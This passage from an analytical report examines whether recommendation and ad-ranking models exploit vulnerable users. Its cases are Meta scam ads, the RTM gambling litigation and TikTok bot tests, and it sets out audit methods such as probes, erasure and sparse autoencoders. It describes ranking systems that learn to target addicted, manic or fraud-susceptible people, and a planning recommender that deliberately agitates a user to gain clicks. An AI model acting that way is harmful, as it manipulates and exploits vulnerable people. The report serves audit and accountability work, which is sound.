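Even if the teenagers did search for these posts, the ranking may have shown them more than they looked for. Someone who looks up diets once a week, for example, may have had a tenth of her feed filled with posts about bodies. Meta could measure this effect by ranking the feeds of a random half of the teenagers without their viewing history. If the gap between the unhappy teenagers and the rest were just as large in that half, ranking by past viewing couldn't be sustaining it. No ranking document made public in the 2026 US social media trials seems to report such a comparison.

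### Test accounts

An automated account has no feelings about its body, so any change in its feed must come from its behaviour and the ranking. *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes an experiment with more than 100 such accounts. The newspaper programmed one to linger on videos about sadness and depression. After about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about those subjects. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot.

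*Driven into Darkness* (Amnesty International, 2023) compared the videos TikTok showed to automated accounts that had displayed an interest in mental health with those it showed to accounts that had not. The accounts posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos shown to the interested accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the other accounts were shown.

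These tests support the idea that ranking can fill a feed with distressing material in response to viewing behaviour alone, without the user first searching for it or feeling bad. But the testers programmed the accounts to linger on sad videos, so the results don't show whether depressed teenagers do the same, or do it more than other teenagers. An account that lingered on football videos would presumably receive a lot of those. The tests also can't measure harm, because no person watched the videos the accounts received.

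A better test would use the behaviour of real patients. Researchers would record how long volunteers with a clinical diagnosis of depression, and healthy volunteers of the same age and sex, watch each kind of video. They would then program one set of accounts to imitate each group. Any difference that developed between the feeds would come from how people with depression actually watch videos.

Researchers could also test weaker proxies by running two sets of accounts that watch the same cooking videos, one at 4 a.m. and the other at noon, and counting the gambling advertisements each set receives. Any difference couldn't be due to an interest in gambling, although different advertising prices at the two hours could still explain it.

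### When the detection was intended

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document by Facebook executives in Australia. The document described how the company could work out from posts, photographs and other activity when young people, some only 14, felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis, which used anonymous and aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves and had never been used to target advertisements.

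If the newspaper's account is right, somebody at Facebook decided to measure feelings of worthlessness and worked out how to do it. This differs from the casino example, in which nobody asks the system to find manic people. Facebook and the newspaper disagreed about what the company did with the measurements.

A deliberate detector is in some ways easier to control than a latent feature, because at least one employee knows it exists and a manager can order its removal. Facebook's denial, even if accurate, does not rule out features that a model might learn without instruction. A company can refuse to sell advertisers access to insecure teenagers while its ad system, trained on clicks, shows those teenagers more ads for diet products because they click on them more often.

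### How susceptibility to fraud becomes an interest

Reuters' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, from November 2025, draws on Meta documents written between 2021 and 2025. According to one, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud. People who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, according to the documents, because Meta's personalisation system is designed to match advertisements to users' interests.

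Suppose a woman clicks on an offer of 80% off a designer brand, one of the scams that police in Singapore reported to Meta. She may simply like bargains, or she may find it unusually hard to recognise a fraud, perhaps because of early dementia. In both cases she is more likely than average to click on a similar offer, so a model can predict her next click without distinguishing between the two. The system then shows her more such offers, whichever reason applies.

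Clicks are only a rough guide to who is susceptible, because many people click out of curiosity and never pay. But if the fraudster reports each payment to the platform as a conversion, the system learns to find people who pay, much as it would learn to find people who lose heavily on the betting site.

This kind of feedback could help explain why a minority of participants in the panel study by Ali, Goetzen and colleagues saw most of the deceptive advertisements. But Reuters doesn't report how many more scam advertisements people see after clicking, or whether the people who click are more often old, ill, lonely or in debt. The documents are good evidence that Meta's staff knew about the feedback, but weaker evidence that it affects people with a particular vulnerability.

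Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. Meta had estimated internally that scams and other prohibited advertisements would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In the remarks Reuters reported, he didn't dispute that personalisation shows more scam advertisements to people who click on them.

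According to Meta's documents, the company banned advertisers it suspected of fraud only if its software was at least 95% certain, and from 2024 it charged other likely scammers more to win an auction. Stone said tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

A penalty of this kind could reduce the total number of scam advertisements while concentrating the rest on the people most likely to fall for them. In an invented example, a fraudster offers $100 for each victim who pays. An average user has a 1 in 20,000 chance of paying, so showing them the advertisement is worth half a cent. A susceptible user has a 1 in 1,000 chance, which makes it worth ten cents. Without the penalty, the fraudster wins both auctions, because the best rival advertisement is worth 0.4 cents for either user.

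Now suppose the penalty makes the fraudster's bid count for a fifth of its value. The advertisement is then worth 0.1 cents in the auction for the average user, which it loses, and two cents in the auction for the susceptible user, which it still wins. Total scam reports would fall, but the susceptible user would see as many scams as before. Meta could check for this by separately measuring how many scam advertisements reach people who have clicked on them before.

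Meta also weighed how much revenue it would lose by removing these advertisements. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers couldn't take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from an estimated 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

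### The betting company's models

An English lawsuit provides the fullest public record of how commercial models treated one addicted person. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler when he opened an account with the online bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017. He later sued the two companies behind the bookmaker, Bonne Terre and Hestview.

The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that a gambler who had lost £46,000 asked a betting company for the data it held on him. Those records and the ones the company disclosed in court filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets.

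The company kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, which seems to rely partly on RTM's lawyers. The company used this data to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. One model disclosed in evidence predicted whether someone who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that the marketing team could encourage the people most likely to respond. Another predicted whether a bingo player would try side games. Others flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

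None of these models had addiction as its target. But a person who can't stop gambling will probably bet during matches as well as before them, try the side games, and show abnormally high activity, which comes close to describing addiction itself. Staff had chosen and named these quantities, so the case is evidence about proxies that a company uses openly. It doesn't show whether any of the models had built a latent feature for addiction. Finding that out would require examining their internal state.

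The company had separate tools for detecting harm. DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* describes how its data scientists used machine learning to find behaviour that suggested a customer needed help. The head of data science said he wanted the work to guide the marketing teams too. It isn't clear whether the company ever used these tools to assess RTM, but it had a system meant to stop marketing to people at high risk.

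That system didn't stop the company from marketing to RTM. Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the trial judge's finding that the company's modelling had identified him as a "high-value" customer but never as risky enough to suppress marketing to him. He had too little money to set off the financial triggers, even when he was spending all he could get.

The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk. Suppose, for example, that a gambling company stops marketing to anyone who loses more than £5,000 in a month. A man who earns £1,800 a month and loses all of it would never reach the limit, but a marketing model that looks at how often he bets may place him among the most active customers.

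In 2017 and 2018 the company sent RTM at least 1,389 marketing emails, and The Guardian reports that he often deposited money as a direct result. The judge described something like a continuous feedback loop, in which the company used customers' responses to its marketing to guide further marketing. When RTM stopped using the platform, the company labelled him a customer to "win back".

The New York Times' *What a gambling app knows about you* describes the same label in the records of a Sky Bet customer called Gregg, who was trying to quit. A predictive model estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started gambling again. A model that predicts future revenue can treat a recovering addict like any other lapsed customer, except that his past spending raises his predicted value.

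The company eventually suspended RTM's account for safer-gambling reasons around the beginning of 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later investigated the company's use of advertising cookies in early 2023. The regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, Computer Weekly reports. The investigation covered a later period and a different practice, so it doesn't show what the company knew about RTM.

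### What the courts decided about consent

RTM argued that the company had no lawful basis for tracking and profiling him and sending him marketing. The company's main defence was that he had consented. Its records showed, for example, that in April 2018 he had ticked boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted its new terms and privacy notice. RTM didn't remember doing this, and said that if he had, it was to make the text go away.

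On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice considered what he had understood and wanted. She also asked whether any lack of understanding was his own free choice, as it is for someone who could read a privacy notice but chooses not to. She concluded that his addiction had impaired his choices too much for his consent to count. The cookies and marketing were therefore unlawful, and so was the profiling, because its only purpose in his case was the marketing.

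Her reasoning is close to Strümke and colleagues' definition of vulnerability. She accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it, but she treated the craving as part of the problem, whereas a model trained on his clicks would have counted it as interest.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously overturned the ruling on 21 April, 15 months after it was made. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, held that consent is something a person communicates, typically by ticking a box. The company must prove that the consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but a court judges all four by looking at what the two sides communicated and the general relationship between them. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and whether he was vulnerable is irrelevant to whether he consented.

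Warby relied on the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes. He also argued that if a hidden addiction could cancel consent, no company could design a system that was certain to comply. Sellers of alcohol would face the same problem, and so would even a company whose customer had ticked the box because someone else was blackmailing him. He acknowledged that regulation may not fully protect problem gamblers, but thought it was for the legislature to fill that gap.

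The company and the Information Commissioner had proposed a compromise in which vulnerability would count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this too, partly because a court would then have to investigate both the customer's state of mind and the company's. But Warby suggested that knowledge might matter under a different rule, that companies must process personal data fairly. It might be unfair to use someone's data when the company knew, or should have known, that a condition had impaired his ability to choose.

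The appeal also corrected Collins Rice's account of the profiling, which had linked the personalised marketing to cookies. The evidence was that the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Restricting online tracking may therefore not prevent exploitation, because a bookmaker has to record bets to pay out winnings, and those records alone may be enough to identify its most compulsive customers.

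### What the company had grounds to know

The company's lawyers conceded that a gambling business can't use its own "legitimate interests", another legal basis for processing data, to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know he is one. Collins Rice made no finding that Sky Betting had such grounds. So neither court decided whether a company knows about an addiction when its models have flagged behaviour caused by the addiction.

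The law blog MediaWrites reports that in *Gibson v Betfair*, another case about a problem gambler, the Court of Appeal agreed that it is extremely difficult to identify problem gamblers from data analysis alone. The court held that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about Gibson's disorder. He had concealed it and repeatedly told the company that he was comfortable with his gambling.

A bookmaker could therefore profit from addiction while truthfully saying that it can't tell which customers are addicted. Mistakenly sending or withholding an email costs it very little. If a flag for abnormally high activity is reliable enough for the bookmaker to use in choosing who gets a better offer, it is presumably reliable enough to use in choosing who should get none.

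RTM has also argued that the data revealed his addiction, or at least problem gambling with implications for his mental health, and so belonged to a category the law protects more strictly. In this report's terms, that is a claim about presence. The Court of Appeal didn't rule on this argument, and said his complaints of unfair processing still had to be resolved.

The consent ruling may also change. The UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, according to its case page for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The page lists whether consent is purely objective as one of the issues, but doesn't show which issues the permission covers.

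## Tests of whether a model encodes a vulnerability and uses it

Strümke and colleagues propose four questions for examining a model such as the betting company's:

| Question | Proposed method |
|---|---|
| Do the training data contain enough information about the vulnerability? | Look for records of its known symptoms |
| Does the model treat vulnerable people differently? | Compare its scores for people with and without the condition, or compare it with a purpose-built detector |
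| Has it built an internal representation of the vulnerability? | Train a probe on its internal activity |
| Does it give weight to features associated with the vulnerability? | Measure how much each input contributes to a prediction |

### Information in the data

Strümke and colleagues would answer the question about data by taking the common symptoms of a condition from a psychiatric manual and flagging any dataset that records related behaviour. This check would flag nearly every platform's data, because timestamped logs reveal irregular sleep.

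The check is more useful for ruling out a system than for implicating one. An advertising model that reads only the article on the page has no record of the visitor from which to infer an episode. An auditor learns little from a positive answer for a platform that keeps long histories.

### Different scores for vulnerable people

For the question about treatment, Strümke and colleagues use the example of people with low impulse control. They would infer that the advertising model probably exploits this vulnerability if it identifies significantly more of these people than of a control group as potential buyers.

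A model can give impulsive people higher average scores without encoding impulsivity. Suppose that 3% of impulsive people and 1% of others buy a pair of trainers after seeing an advertisement. A model whose predictions match the real purchase rates in both groups must give them average scores of 3% and 1%, however it arrives at those scores. The difference shows an auditor only that impulsive people buy more trainers, which the auditor could also have learned from the shop's sales records.

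Age might be the reason. Suppose that 4% of people under 25 buy the trainers and 0.5% of older people do, whether or not they are impulsive. If 71% of the impulsive group and 14% of the control group are under 25, a model that uses only age will produce the same averages of 3% and 1%.

Choosing a control group of the same age would solve this problem. Matching people on past purchases is riskier, because impulsiveness may have caused those purchases, and the matching would then hide part of the effect the auditor is looking for. For a temporary condition, it would be better to compare each person with themselves at other times. If the woman in the casino case scores much higher this week than in her ordinary weeks, her age and lasting tastes can't be the reason.

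A model may also be using a vulnerability even if people with and without it get equal scores. People in a manic episode might have less money left to spend, which lowers their scores, while the episode itself raises them by the same amount.

When the auditor doesn't know who is vulnerable, Strümke and colleagues suggest deliberately training a detector, "model C", to recognise the vulnerability. The auditor runs the detector and the advertising model on the same group and counts how many people both models select. The two models don't need the same inputs, because different behaviours can reveal the same condition.

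Strümke and Slavkovik had put this idea into a formula in 2022. In its most practical version, the advertising model passes if

P(advertising model selects a person | detector flags that person) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number that the auditor chooses. This version doesn't require anyone's diagnosis. Two other versions count only people whom the detector has flagged correctly, so the auditor would need to know who is really vulnerable.

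The formula is flawed because it ignores how often the advertising model selects users outside the vulnerable group. With ε at 5%, a soap advertisement shown to 40% of all users would fail the test for every vulnerable group. A casino advertisement would pass if it reached 4% of flagged users and 0.5% of the rest, an eightfold difference. Comparing the rates for flagged and unflagged users would fix this.

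The detector's mistakes are harder to fix. In the earlier casino example, a detector that relied on night activity would flag 6,100 users, of whom only 1,200 were manic. An advertising model for late-night pizza might select almost the same people. The overlap would seem to show that the advertising model was targeting manic people, even if mania had no effect on pizza orders. Strümke and Slavkovik acknowledge that their method relies on the detector modelling the vulnerability correctly.

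### The weight of each input

Strümke and colleagues suggest using methods such as SHAP to find out which inputs matter. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction.

In the casino example, the predicted chance of a booking was 1.0% for users with neither night activity nor a sudden rise in spending, 1.8% for users with one of these signals, and 7.7% for users with both. Adding night activity first raises the prediction by 0.8 percentage points, while adding it after the rise in spending raises it by 5.9 points. Its share of the total increase is the average of the two, 3.35 points, and the rise in spending gets the other 3.35.

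A psychologist would then judge whether the heavily weighted inputs suggest a vulnerability, and here might well recognise mania. But night activity would also get a large share in a model used to sell pizza to shift workers, so the share doesn't show why the input matters. When a model adds up forty ordinary habits, each contributes only about 0.1 points, so none stands out.

These methods also describe inputs, whereas the original question was about latent features. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) similarly notes that, for recommenders, such methods can explain individual predictions but typically don't reveal how the embedding space is organised. Strümke and Slavkovik thought that describing latent features in a form comparable with psychological traits might require concepts that humans don't have.

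### Reading the internal state

To test whether a model represents a vulnerability internally, the auditor trains a probe to predict the vulnerability from the activity of the model's internal layers. Strümke and colleagues treat the probe's accuracy as a measure of how fully the model represents the vulnerability. If the probe succeeds on a layer close to the output, they assume that the model uses the information.

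Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe can succeed because of what the probe itself has learned. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the internal state of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict that. ELMo can't have learned these random categories, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's category.

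| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random categories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learned a nonsense task nearly as well. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, still presents this comparison as a way to check a probe.

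*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to how Hewitt and Liang built the random task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task gives it the same category every time, which rewards memorising and doesn't resemble real language.

An auditor also needs to adapt the comparison before using it on people. If every user gets a random label, no probe can predict the labels of users it hasn't seen better than chance, so even a poor probe will pass. Memorising becomes a danger when the same person appears several times, for example with one embedding for each week. A probe trained on some of the woman's weeks and tested on others might label her as ill from her taste in hotels, because her training weeks had that label. The auditor can prevent this by putting all of each person's weeks in either the training data or the test data.

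Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the last layer before the output holds two numbers, x and y, and the model's score for the casino advertisement is x + y. If a manic episode raises x by 1 and lowers y by 1, a probe can detect it from x − y, but the score stays the same. Since this can happen even in the last layer, a probe's success on a late layer doesn't establish that the model relies on the information.

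In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) distinguish three possible relationships between two tasks. The tasks may rely on different features, rely on the same features with different weights, or be so closely correlated that solving one partly solves the other. A probe will succeed in the second and third cases, but information about one task matters for the other only in the third. Glocker and colleagues were responding to research by Gichoya and colleagues on race in medical scans, which had also found that a probe could predict race from the internal state of models trained to detect disease.

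Some dispute that the distinction between encoding an attribute and using it matters much in practice. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images all encoded age, race and sex, and argued that this encoding leads to unequal performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes testing such claims by measuring whether models that encode an attribute more strongly are also less fair. A platform could similarly train versions of its model that encode mania to different degrees, and check whether those that encode it most strongly also show manic users the most casino advertisements.

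### Erasing the information

A more direct test is to remove the information from the model's internal state and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, and deleted from BERT's internal state the directions the probe relied on. They repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer.

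Deleting anything at all might damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. They measured how often BERT's last layer could still identify the correct word:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Before erasure | After random erasure | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
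| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The probe identified where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy. The result for phrases depends somewhat on the task. When BERT predicted a hidden word, erasing the phrase information lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random erasure lowered it to 57.5%.

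Another control tested whether the erasure had removed too much. The model was given the true value of the erased property, and its last layer was retrained. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered completely, so the erased property could account for the loss. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered only to 74%, probably because erasing them meant removing 738 directions, which also removed a lot of unrelated information.

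Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They trained classifiers to recognise ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from six image models' embeddings of 230,697 X-rays. They then removed each of 24 patient characteristics from the embeddings in turn, retrained the classifiers, and measured how much the AUC fell.

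A probe could identify the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.94, but removing sex lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to identify, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings the most, by 0.018. Removing depression, among other characteristics, made almost no difference. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding among the patients best predicted the effect of removing it, explaining about half of the variation. For an advertising audit, this suggests starting with the conditions most strongly associated with buying the product.

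Kim and colleagues retrained their classifiers after each removal, whereas Elazar and colleagues left BERT's last layer unchanged in their main test. In an audit, leaving the ranking model unchanged tests whether the model now in service relies on the information, while retraining tests whether a new model could do without it. A casino model might rely heavily on an estimate of mania today and still perform as well when retrained without it, because hotel searches could take its place.

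### Copying activations and adjusting single features

Erasure puts the model into a state that might never occur in practice. The auditor can instead copy part of the model's internal state for one user into its state for another. The auditor pairs the woman with someone of the same age and similar travel habits who isn't manic, replaces the part of the model's state for her that indicates an episode with the corresponding part for the other person, and lets the model finish its calculation. If her score for the casino advertisement falls, the copied part affects the output. Copying the entire state would prove nothing, because the model would give her the other person's score.

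*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) uses a similar method on recommenders based on language models, which read a user's profile as text. It compares pairs of prompts that differ in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man", and measures how much the model's internal state and its list of recommended books, films or games change. This can reveal an internal shift that hardly affects the list, but copying part of the state would also show whether a particular shift caused a particular change in the list.

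Sparse autoencoders offer a third way to intervene. These networks represent an embedding with many units, only a few of which are active for any one user. The hope is that each unit corresponds to one recognisable thing, as with Arviv and colleagues' horror-film unit. The auditor can change one unit, convert the result back into an embedding, and see how the recommendations change.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tried this on recommenders trained only on the order in which people had watched films or played songs. One unit responded to science fiction. For a user who was mostly recommended action films and thrillers, setting the unit to 5 filled the list of recommendations with science fiction. Setting it to −2 for another user removed every science-fiction film. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses a similar method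 to steer a different type of recommender towards a chosen theme.

However, a value of 5 is higher than almost any in real data. The experiment shows that the unit can change the recommendations, but not that it has much influence at ordinary values. An audit for mania should therefore set the unit to the value it has in the woman's ordinary weeks.

Klenitskiy and colleagues also compared their units with directions found by linear probes trained on genre labels. The probes matched the genres more closely, with an average correlation of 0.7 against 0.44 for the units, but steering with either worked about equally well. An auditor who has labelled patients may therefore not need a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder can produce candidates without labels, although someone still has to work out what each unit represents.

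Adjusting chosen units should have more effect than adjusting random ones. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) tested this in *From Insight to Intervention* by trying to make a recommender less biased towards popular items. They adjusted the units that responded most differently to popular and unpopular items. On a film dataset, 57% of films then appeared in users' recommendations at least five times. Making the same adjustments to random units gave 48%, and adding random noise to the chosen units gave 47%. The advantage was smaller on a restaurant dataset, where adjusting only the units most strongly linked to popularity worked slightly less well than adjusting random ones.

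These experiments show that an auditor could run such tests on a recommender. They concerned gender, genres and popularity, so they don't show whether any recommender uses information about a mental illness.

### An invented audit of a casino advertisement

The following audit combines these methods, using invented numbers. A platform has 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 are in a manic episode, and the auditor knows which ones. The ranking model shows a casino advertisement to 350 of the manic users (17.5%) and 4,900 of the others (5%).

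The auditor starts with a linear probe on the model's last layer. On people not used to train the probe, it identifies manic users with an AUC of 0.80. Age and gender alone give an AUC of 0.58, and a probe on the same network before training gives 0.62. So training seems to have made manic episodes easier to detect from the last layer, and the model encodes more than age and gender.

Next, the auditor erases the direction the probe found, without retraining the model, and checks that new linear probes do no better than chance. The auditor keeps the total number of advertisements at 5,250 so a general rise or fall in scores can't affect the comparison.

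| Change to the model | Manic users shown the advertisement | Other users shown the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 350 (17.5%) | 4,900 (5.0%) |
| Random direction erased | 345 (17.3%) | 4,905 (5.0%) |
| Mania direction erased | 155 (7.8%) | 5,095 (5.2%) |

Erasing the mania direction reduces the number of manic users who see the advertisement by 195, while erasing a random direction reduces it by five. This is good evidence that the model uses information in the mania direction. Manic users still see the advertisement more often than others do. This may be because they search for hotels more often, or because the erasure left some information about mania in the model. If a neural-network probe can still detect the manic episode with an AUC of 0.60, some information has survived.

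The auditor then pairs each manic user with a similar user who isn't manic and swaps their values along the mania direction. The number of manic users who would see the advertisement falls from 350 to 145, while the number among their partners rises from 140 to 340. Changing this one value, within the range found in real users, is enough to shift the advertisement's audience from mostly manic users to mostly users who aren't manic.

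A different result would be evidence against use. Suppose the probe again had an AUC of 0.80, but 345 manic users still saw the advertisement after the auditor erased the mania direction, the same number as after erasing a random direction. If a neural-network probe also failed on the erased state, and exchanging values between partners made no difference, the auditor could conclude that the model encodes the episode but doesn't use it for this advertisement. The evidence would be stronger if flexible probes trained on many patients found nothing in the last layer, because the model computes its score from that layer and can't respond to information the layer doesn't contain.

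A failed linear probe, low SHAP values, equal average scores or finding no effect in a small sample would not rule out that the model uses the vulnerability. With only 50 manic volunteers, about nine would see the advertisement, and the auditor could easily miss an effect that changed the outcome for one person in a hundred. Kim and colleagues report the smallest effect their fairness test could have detected in their X-ray study, and an advertising audit should do the same. Comparing scores instead of advertisements shown would also help, since a score can change without crossing the threshold for showing the advertisement.

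### When erasure misleads, and what it costs

Erasure works best if the information lies in a few directions that serve no other purpose. It works less well on the model that adds up forty habits. Each habit is somewhat more common among manic users, so the best way to detect mania from the habits is to count them. A probe that did this would have an AUC of about 0.85. But the model also bases its booking score on the count, so erasing the probe's direction erases the entire score, and the model can only show the advertisement at random.

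The auditor might take this collapse as proof that the model depends on mania, when the model had learned only that people with these habits book more often. Giving the true diagnosis back to the model, as in Elazar and colleagues' second control, would expose the mistake. The predictions wouldn't fully recover, because the diagnosis can't replace the information the model got from everyone else's habits.

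*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this problem is general. Probes are difficult to train to ignore features that merely correlate with their target, so removing the features a probe relies on may remove the wrong ones. An auditor who believed she had erased only a model's features for mania might also have erased its features for shift work.

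Erasure can also remove too little. After Kim and colleagues removed sex and race from the X-ray embeddings with a linear method, a neural network could still identify both sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91). They repeated the test for five characteristics with a non-linear method and got the same order of importance, so the incomplete erasure doesn't seem to affect their main result. But a company that used linear erasure to protect users could leave most of the information in place.

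Information about a vulnerability can also enter the model through another input. If an auditor erased mania only from the stored embedding in a system like Meta's, the model might infer it again from what the woman had done in the last hour.

If erasure works as a remedy, it reduces sales. In the invented audit, suppose that 10% of manic users and 1% of others make a booking after seeing the advertisement. Erasure would then reduce bookings from 84 to about 66. The casino would lose about 20 bookings from manic users and gain about two from the rest, so the entire loss would come from the people the remedy protects. The loss would be much smaller for a product that manic users buy no more often than others do.

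The company would also have to repeat the work whenever it trained a new model, because the same information could end up in a different direction. Erasing mania from an embedding that many systems share would prevent helpful uses of the information too, such as hiding gambling advertisements during a manic episode.

### The need for people labelled as vulnerable

Almost all these tests need labels showing who is vulnerable, which the auditor in the invented example had for mania. Strümke and colleagues consider it too risky to create, store and use datasets that describe people's vulnerabilities, and suggest generating synthetic data from psychological descriptions instead.

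Ahmadov and Mansoury created synthetic users who had chosen only very popular items or only very unpopular ones, and looked for units that responded differently to the two groups. The units they found also responded to real users with similar tastes. Ahmadov and Mansoury suggest that the same approach could work for gender bias.

But popularity is easy to simulate because anyone can count how often people choose an item. A synthetic manic user would show only the behaviours that the auditor already associates with mania. If those are staying up all night and spending freely, the test will show how the model responds to users who do both, but real patients may behave differently. For example, the study by Wang and colleagues gives an auditor little reason to simulate depressed people as heavy online shoppers.

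Synthetic users are still useful for the narrower purpose of testing how a platform responds to certain behavior. If it shows far more casino advertisements to simulated users who stop sleeping and start spending, a regulator might want to act whether or not the model represents mania. But synthetic users can't show how often real patients trigger the same response, or that a model is safe for those patients.

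Data from consenting volunteers would give a better answer. A clinic could ask patients, while they are well, whether researchers may later compare the dates of their episodes with their platform records. The sample would be small and would leave out people who never sought treatment, but the episodes would be real. The clinic could send the diagnoses to an independent auditor instead of the platform. The auditor would need to combine them with the embeddings and could publish only overall results.

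This would not remove the danger entirely, because a good probe can itself detect mania. If the platform needs the probe's direction to erase the information, the audit gives it a way to find manic users that it may not have had before.

Strümke and colleagues have the same worry about model C. They ask who should develop such models, whom we could trust to use them, and whether a model that contains latent features of a vulnerability is itself sensitive information. They still defend building such models, because they think models that identify vulnerable people accidentally or covertly pose a far greater risk. But they insist that platforms shouldn't ask all their users about their mental health to make such models possible.

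Their position is hard to reconcile with their rejection of labelled data, since they say that model C requires diagnostic information about individuals. Training it on synthetic people would avoid the privacy problem, but the detector might then fail on real patients, as the models trained on Twitter users did in Ernala and colleagues' study. The 2022 formula only partly solves the problem. Once someone has built a reliable detector from one group of patients, auditors could use it on many models without collecting new diagnoses.

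Access to the models is the other obstacle. Strümke and colleagues don't expect companies to open proprietary models to research groups, and think that only regulators can demand access. To compare scores, a regulator would only need to submit records and see the results. Probes and erasure would require access to the model's internal state, and for erasure the regulator would also need to change that state and rerun the ranking.

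Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which Strümke and colleagues quote, very large platforms should assess their recommenders and, where necessary, adjust them to reduce biases that lead to discrimination against people in vulnerable situations. But a regulator with full access to a recommender would still not know which users were ill. The platform may not know either, so ordering it to hand over its data might not provide that information.

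## How to tell incidental from deliberate exploitation

A successful erasure test shows that a model uses what it encodes about a manic episode. It can't show whether anyone intended this, because two companies could run the same model, one unaware of what it had learned and the other relying on it. The model, the company that builds and runs it, or the advertiser could be exploiting the vulnerability deliberately.

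### Whether a model can intend an outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues define intention in a way that applies to software as well as people. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. When Alice waters her plants, she intends them to grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

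In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and U its utility. The agent intends the outcome O if, for some alternative,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as π would have made it]

A further condition excludes any outcome that isn't needed to make the alternative as good.

In the earlier example of two posts, the calm one had a 10% chance of a click. The agitating one had only an 8% chance but raised the chance for each later post to 12% by making the user restless. Suppose something else, such as a noisy street, were certain to make her restless after the first post. The expected clicks over ten posts would then be:

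| | Calm post first | Agitating post first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Restlessness guaranteed | 1.18 | 1.16 |

A system that plans over ten posts shows the agitating post first, but it would show the calm one first if the user were going to be restless anyway. The system therefore intends to make her restless, by Ward and colleagues' definition.

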